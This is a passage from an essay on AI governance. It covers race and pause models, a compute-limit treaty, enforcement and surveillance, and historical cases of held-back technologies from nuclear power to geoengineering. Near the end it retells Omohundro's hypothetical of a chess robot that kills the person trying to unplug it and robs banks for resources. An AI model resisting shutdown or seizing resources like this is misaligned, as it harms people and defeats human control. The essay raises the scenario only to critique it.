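Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

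With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and 80% for five. With two teams and half the enmity, it drops to zero, because neither team minds losing enough to risk a disaster.

More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two enemies can see each other's capabilities. A leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and it cuts more when its lead is smaller.

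The model doesn't show that inspections would make a pause more dangerous, even though they give rivals this kind of knowledge, because its teams can respond to what they learn only by changing their precautions. They can't agree to stop, or threaten to restart if a rival cheats. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and making agreements that would let teams escape the equilibrium, though they note that secrecy could get in the way. Their model is evidence that a race can be very dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster, but not that a race must happen, because they assumed the race at the start.

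### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a way for the United States and China to stop together. Its *AI 2040* presents this proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation.

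In the proposal, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. The proposal assumes that people can slow down superintelligence but cannot prevent it altogether, as Axios' *First look* (2026) explains. On this view, superintelligence is inevitable eventually, but not by 2030. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers."

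Plan A does not depend on good faith. Even a critical essay, *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, praises how it deters cheating. Each side's newest computers would be on territory the other side could reach, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing the machines it needed to benefit from breaking it. In the tables, this lowers the payoff for racing alone.

The AI Futures Project also considered a secret Chinese programme. It put the programme's chance of success in the scenario below 10% and concluded that China would not find it worth trying. A reader commenting on the project's blog objected that China could gain just by slowing America down, even if the secret programme failed. China's declared programme would also have to pause, which weakens the objection. But the reader is right that a small chance of success is not enough to deter a government, which must also stand to lose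 something if it fails.

As of mid-2026 neither government seemed close to such a deal. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them.

### Why an agreement has a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a pause like the one in Plan A could hold. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader's discoveries). In the simplest version, each month the follower's research adds a fixed amount *a* and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up in (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

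A follower needs more time to catch a halted leader than the length of its original lag, because it has less to copy as it catches up. In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

A leader can therefore pause alone for a while. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, nearly as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause can continue, and after 36 months it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2.3%.

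Those low figures rest on the assumption that the first country to reach the top level also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening. If the other country carries on to the end, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79% rather than 7%.

In Gan's model, some domestic rules are worse than no rules. A ceiling on monthly risk reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if it has no rival. With a racing follower, the same rule raises the world's chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader just when AI is most dangerous and lets the follower catch up. Devoting 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout works much better, with a 41% chance of catastrophe.

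The agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, 1 from a joint race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. Both pay for monitoring that may reveal a secret advance. If it does so within the response window, the other country restarts, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. When the follower cheats, this window is the time it needs to catch up, minus any delay before the leader can restart.

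Monitoring has to deter cheating, but it also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept.

1. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, it exposes a cheat within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*).
2. With Gan's payoffs, cheating stops paying once that probability reaches about 32%. Over a 12-month window, this takes about 0.032 findings a month.
3. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × *m*. Neither will therefore pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month.
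4. At that limit, monitoring deters a cheat only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

The window, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up, shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts two years later. In month 18.9 the window falls below 6.89 months. From then on, the agreement is not worth what it takes to deter the follower, although the follower's AI is no closer to the leader's than when the pause began.

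The table gives the last month in which cooperation holds when one feature of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
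| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month secret lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more rewarding. The game runs only to month 31.8 because, after that, a cheat could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need better terms than any of these, or governments would have to tighten its terms along the way.

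These dates follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe without any pacing are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself. The lag has the best independent support. In testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

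Gan values control of the future at four times as much as survival without it, and says that no evidence guides these values. If control were worth only as much as survival, his formulas would give 1.15 for a joint pause and 0.8 for a successful cheat. If the other country advanced, waiting would bring 0.6 and joining the race 0.1. Each country would then do best to hold back whatever its rival did, even without inspectors. The dilemma thus comes largely from how much governments want to dominate, which leaders and voters can change.

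Greater fear of a race does not always help cooperation, though. The payoffs above assume that a joint race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. At the 80% risk in Gan's simulation, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 28% risk, cooperation would be worth so little that it would collapse almost at once.

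Deterrence in Gan's sense also leaves a lot of danger. Cheating is not worthwhile for the follower, but if it cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of getting away with it. To push that chance below 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is over three times what they would agree to pay for. On the other hand, Gan treats losing the lead as decisive even if the loss is temporary. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause while the follower cheats still reaches the top level first after restarting. If only reaching the top level first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

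Even when all the conditions hold, all rivals racing is still an equilibrium. The model therefore shows that rivals could sometimes gain by keeping an agreement to stop, but it gives no reason to expect them to make one.

### A treaty based on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further than Plan A and drafted a treaty that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their treaty limits the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that anyone may use to train a model:

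- Above 10^24 operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they could train models freely.

The ceiling on training is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, so developers could not train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

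The United States and China would lead the coalition and admit other countries to its executive council where necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their estimate is half of Gan's because they do not account for the follower slowing down once it has less to copy. They expect that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would give the world a couple of years. The coalition would therefore pressure other countries with export controls and sanctions, and disrupt their projects if these measures failed.

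Limits on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, an amount the treaty does not monitor. The treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well. This is its most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues themselves say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

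The shrinking window in Gan's model would be a problem for this treaty too. The window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so freezing the number of chips would stop it from shrinking. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but let factories keep making them, which they acknowledge shortens the time a country would need to break out. They say that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of existing AI and to make the treaty easier to accept, though they admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

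### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's co-authors and not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the ways they could lose that option into four groups:

| Group | What could happen | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing or new chips, or cannot trust the monitoring | None of these |
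| Training limits | Developers train across many small sites, need less computing power, find new methods or evade limits on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running times |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can sustain itself | All of these |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, enforcement lacks force or international relations worsen | None of these |

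The irreversible changes all involve knowledge or software. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and the files for a leading open-weight model take up only about a terabyte. Once such a model exists, its owner cannot reliably prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, while they only have to monitor large training sites.

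Barnett's ratings of what people can reverse are judgments rather than measurements. The estimates he cites for how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the treaty's ban limit would fall below its monitoring limit in little more than a year, instead of four. He also says nobody will be able to recognise a point of no return in advance.

If Barnett is right, superintelligence could be avoidable in 2026 but inevitable a few years later because of what people chose in the meantime. He recommends relatively cheap measures to keep the choice open, such as tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated and beginning talks between the United States and China. A government can support these without deciding that it wants a pause.

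### Chinese models in American companies

A congressional investigation of open-weight models gives a real example of the dependence that Barnett describes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party studied three American companies that use Chinese models in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, from November 2026: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Companies choose such models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts.

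The committees' chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese AI models could similarly take years and cost billions. In their own foreword, however, the chairmen say that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work". They add that models are much harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

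This supports Barnett's point about copies more than his point about dependence. The American companies depend on models that already exist, and both the treaty and Barnett's plan would let them keep using those models. Airbnb, for example, could accept a ban on training more powerful models without turning off its assistant. Restraint costs more when companies and investors depend on AI continuing to improve, but these three cases don't establish that they do. The chairmen also want to build an American alternative. That would reduce dependence on China but not on AI, and nobody could recall the alternative either if it were catastrophically dangerous.

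The House Homeland Security Committee also says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the six months Gan assumes. But the follower in Gan's model takes 12 months to catch up only because it copies so much. If Chinese companies can now do more of the work themselves, the response window is shorter.

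### Whether enforcement needs mass surveillance

Some opponents of a pause accept that rivals might agree to one but think enforcing it would be intolerable. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an argument about this at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

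Hodak's claim is hard to defend for the largest training runs. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Barnett says that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Governments could inspect those buildings and track new chips from the factory without looking at anybody's laptop. The small share elsewhere still matters, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of the total that is. If 1% of the world's chips were enough to train a dangerous model, someone could still train one after inspectors had found the other 99%.

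Limits on research would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues propose verifying them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. The limits would seriously restrict those people's freedom, but would fall far short of watching a whole population. Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative to a treaty may be more authoritarian, since an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That argument depends on their expectation that superintelligence is near, whereas the new inspection powers would exist from the day the treaty took effect.

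Hodak's objection gets stronger as algorithms improve. Inspecting data centres would no longer be enough if a few consumer computers could train a dangerous model, or run one that somebody had released. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Delay could therefore lead to the choice Hodak fears, between monitoring everyone and giving up on restraint.

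## What history shows about technologies that were held back

Hodak's objection about surveillance goes back at least to 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised it against his own proposal. His Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" called for giving up some technologies altogether. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", or limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy accepted that this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

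His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could easily copy them, so the United States was safer not developing them. This reasoning applies well to AI models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy.

But the precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and kept working on such weapons in secret. The United States gave up little, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Joy himself pointed out that governments had developed the worst weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy from May 2000, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

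### Maas's survey

Joy relied mainly on one example, but *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists more than twenty. Maas searched the public record for technologies that looked promising in their day but that people delayed, dropped or never built, and sorted them by apparent cause. He calls them candidate cases and describes the essay as work in progress. He did not count the promising technologies that people did build, so his list cannot show how often restraint happens.

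Some of his cases are delays. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, because nobody thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have been delayed for decades because early hardware drew money and attention to a rival approach. These delays are evidence against the determinist claim that an invention appears soon after it becomes possible. But most of them are not examples of restraint, in which people weigh a danger and decide to wait.

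The cases of deliberate abandonment are more relevant:

- States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, or "death dust", which would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.
- The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it.
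- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early national computer network.
- In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

People had different reasons for stopping. Maas says that some officials thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases the cause was political instability, rivalry between institutions or diplomatic bargaining. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure only "in a few cases". His list shows that many things besides technical failure can stop a technology, but it contains few clear examples of people giving up a working technology because it was dangerous. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the most impressive cases, since it was clear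 by 1945 that the bomb worked and mattered in war. But a country under an ally's nuclear protection had less to lose by stopping.

### What three resisted technologies were worth

Jeffrey Heninger used a stricter test in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a set of case studies for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He looked for cases where a person or institution could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others.

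| Technology | Value forgone, as Heninger estimates it | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century, for direct costs of $1–10 billion a year | Opposition from scientists and campaigners, which stopped outdoor experiments |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | Safety rules that made new plants too expensive |
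| Challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Ethics boards with more to lose from approval than from delay |

In the United States, nuclear reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Heninger attributes this to ever stricter safety rules, some of which regulators changed during construction. He is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

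To estimate the loss, he supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, switches from coal to nuclear power. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the switch would save $16 billion a year. Coal pollution kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, so the switch would also save around 20,000 lives a year. However, he assumes that American companies could build reactors far more cheaply, as South Korean ones do. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the financial saving would nearly disappear and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000.

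Germany and Italy rejected nuclear power more openly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government decided to close all its nuclear plants, and the last shut down in April 2023. Closing about half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused some 1,100 deaths a year, while saving $0.2 billion a year on waste and accident risk. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94% opposed it. By contrast, France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

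AI is now putting pressure on this restraint. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear safety regulation to power AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry for the Benefit of AI* says the nuclear revival serves AI companies almost exclusively, and that its supporters use the race with China to justify dropping Cold War safety thresholds.

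The vaccine case is weaker than its large figures make it look. In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately expose them to the disease, so they learn in about two months whether the vaccine works. Some 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials, but researchers ran only one, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger blames the incentives of ethics boards, which get little credit for approving a study that succeeds and a lot of criticism for approving one that goes wrong. He estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, which would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion.

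That estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But the fastest preparation Heninger cites takes eight months, for work such as producing the virus safely and finding the right dose. If researchers had started in January 2020, they would have finished the trial in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. The delay may therefore have done almost no harm, unless researchers could have skipped most of the preparation, a possibility Heninger considers but calls very speculative.

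### Geoengineering from proposal to cancellation

Geoengineering is the closest of the three to AI, because a single country could change conditions for everyone. The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as volcanic eruptions do. Scientists published the first papers on reflecting sunlight in the 1960s.

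The people who together had the most to gain had no single institution to act for them. Heninger considered who might have acted instead. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. Oil companies could keep their markets but would risk a backlash. A large country could afford the whole programme and might make a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which is a serious incentive but only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide benefit.

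Scientists were the main obstacle at first. Until 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

The dispute then moved from publications to experiments. David Keith and Frank Keutsch at Harvard designed SCoPEx, an experiment in which a balloon would release a small quantity of particles into the stratosphere so that instruments could measure how they behaved. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard set up an external committee in 2019 to advise on the experiment. The team planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) explains that this flight would only have tested whether the balloon could later carry the equipment.

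The Harvard Crimson reported that the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected in a letter, and that the climate activist Greta Thunberg also criticised the project. The advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people. The research team, the Keutsch Group, said it fully supported the recommendation. No flight followed, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was "no longer pursuing the experiment" (Harvey, *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, 2024). Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard's Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* (2024) credits years of sustained resistance for the cancellation.

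No government had to ban geoengineering to hold it back. According to Heninger, most climate scientists oppose it, so the reports of the UN's climate panel do not recommend experiments and public agencies rarely pay for them. Environmental groups then fight the few projects that find money. Large countries will not deploy the technology without experiments that measure its risks. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, notes that opponents of the experiments cite the lack of evidence that the technology is safe, but that this evidence is lacking because they stop the experiments.

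Restraint on deploying sunlight reflection technology has lasted. As late as December 2026, Kushnir wrote in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world had not decided whether to use it. But restraint on research is breaking down. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). ARIA, the British research agency that published *Who decides?* (2026), is spending £56.8 million on a climate cooling programme. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders in November.

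The climate economist Gernot Wagner warned of something like this when Harvard gave up. He told *MIT Tech Review* that if responsible researchers stay away, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". This is the argument that someone worse will do it, applied to climate science. So far, events only partly support it. Private money has moved in, but the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

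The taboo has ended and funding has arrived, but the years without experiments still delay the technology. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a plan from a group that wants the question settled, sets out three stages of research before any monitored cooling. The three stages together would cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion, and would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another.

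Geoengineering may also have been worth less than the trillions Heninger estimates. He thinks its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Gruener (2026) says in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use it responsibly. If it turned out to be unusable, people would have missed out only on learning that.

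### The Baruch Plan

Unlike these three technologies, the atomic bomb promised a decisive advantage in war, and the attempt to restrain it failed. Joy recalls that fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, but that the project continued after Germany surrendered. A year later the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that researchers tend to treat the plan as a warning.

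The American plan to put atomic energy under international control started as a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote for the State Department in March 1946. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

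President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how he wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the UN Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets while the United States gave up little. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and ten years later the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

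Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also valued the talks mainly for propaganda and for information about the American programme. This makes it hard to say whether a fairer plan would have succeeded.

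One lesson Hatz reports is that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI while American companies are ahead would lock in their lead, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what they would get in return. Hatz also reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. By then it was much too late to prevent the arms race between them, but a treaty could still limit how many other countries joined the race.

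The Baruch Plan is a single case, and its differences from AI could make an international agreement on AI easier or harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other and have less incompatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did. But negotiators in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the dangers of advanced AI are more theoretical.

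### Missing cases and doubtful ones

Maas thinks lists like his undercount cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but forget the weapons that were planned and never built. Some governments will have dropped projects without leaving a public record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so overlook the decision to stop developing it.

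The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Maas says that electric cars, which sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, lost partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. When he shared his essay on a forum, one reader found this deeply implausible and pointed to the weakness of batteries. Another replied that the two explanations could not be separated, because buyers thought electric cars feminine partly for their short range, and more demand would have brought more investment in batteries. The second reader may be right, but if so the case is no use as evidence of restraint, because nobody can tell from it whether people gave up a technology that would have been profitable.

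A similar example is the "assembler", a tiny machine that Joy feared could build almost anything, including copies of itself. In 2000 he expected a breakthrough within 20 years that would lead to assemblers, but nobody has built one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology among plausible cases of restraint that the group has not investigated. But physicists had earlier persuaded Joy that assemblers might not work, and if they were right, no restraint was needed to prevent them.

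Korzekwa's main doubt about the AI Impacts cases is who could have collected the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone a little, but no electricity company can charge for it. He is not sure whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This matters for AI because a company resists much less temptation when it gives up something that would mostly benefit others.

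The case against strict determinism still holds despite these problems, because it needs only one clear counterexample and German nuclear power is one. Estimating the odds that AI will be held back would also require knowing how many equally tempting technologies people went ahead with, and neither Maas nor AI Impacts has counted them.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objects to historical analogies altogether because they can't account for unprecedented change. For example, the commenter says, cheap surveillance would let states enforce policies they couldn't enforce before. If so, the past could make restraint look harder than it will be, though that restraint would rely on the kind of surveillance Joy and Hodak both feared.

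### How AI compares

| Feature | Technologies that people held back | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit along the way | Often none until the end of a long, uncertain project | Companies sell each new generation of models |
| Number of actors | Often a single institution in charge | Several companies, in competing countries |
| Visibility of inputs | High for reactors and nuclear material | High for large groups of chips, low for software and ideas |
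| Public aversion | Strong against nuclear power and geoengineering | Weak or absent as a brake, in Maas's judgment in 2022 |
| Military value | Low in the three AI Impacts cases, high for nuclear weapons | High, with no obvious limit |

Maas concludes that several features that helped people hold back technologies in the past are weak or absent in AI: long projects with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible. He writes that the history of restraint is no "blueprint for a reliable policy path".

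Profit is probably the most important difference between AI and the technologies that were held back. Stopping AI development would take away income that companies already expect, whereas the cancelled nuclear-powered aircraft had never earned anything. Korzekwa thinks companies will find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Military value also makes AI harder to hold back. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while nobody can see a comparable point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Public aversion is the feature most likely to have changed, because Maas wrote a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

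The best argument that AI could be held back is that chipmaking and frontier AI development are concentrated in a few companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need specific, unevenly distributed materials. AI as a whole doesn't fit that description, but training frontier models partly does. Hatz reports that many researchers want to control advanced chips much as governments control nuclear material, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. The small number of frontier AI companies, which Borretti stresses, would also help regulators.

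This parallel has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect, and a trained model, unlike nuclear material, can be copied and posted online. Korzekwa adds that a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Bottlenecks also may not last. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that the planners of 1946 thought uranium was rare enough for one authority to own, but prospectors had found far more of it by the 1950s. Better algorithms could likewise make chips less of a bottleneck.

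AI may also require more complete restraint than nuclear power did. Twice as many reactors produce about twice as much waste, so Italy's refusal to build them reduced the danger even though France kept building. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint would fail if even one country kept building, as France did.

Geoengineering shares this feature, yet people have held back from using it. But the taboo worked while only a handful of scientists studied the subject and nobody made money from it. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work on AI in general, since so many people have already built careers in it. A taboo might be more likely to work on a method that few researchers have tried and no company yet sells. The research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would partly cover such methods.

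## Arguments over whether to fear the technology or the people who use it

Many writers think a taboo on AI would have the wrong target, even if it could hold the technology back. They see AI as a tool and think people should worry about whoever builds it, owns it and decides where to use it.

### The case against fearing the machine

Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), trace much of the fear of runaway AI to three mistakes. One is "sociotechnical blindness", or forgetting the people and institutions without which a program does nothing. A trading program, which is only lines of code, moves money because people connected it to a stock exchange, keep the exchange running and care about the results. They compare imagining AI carrying on without people to imagining a stock exchange that bots keep running when nobody wants to make money.

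Another mistake, made by people outside engineering, is to hear "autonomous" and imagine free will. Engineers call a program autonomous if it responds to data they did not supply or moves without a driver, and a robot vacuum cleaner meets that standard. Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a chess-playing robot described by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In his scenario, nobody told the robot to value human life, so it kills the person who tries to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who "put the knife in the hand of the robot", since people would have had to build its arms, sensors and software or give it the means to get them.

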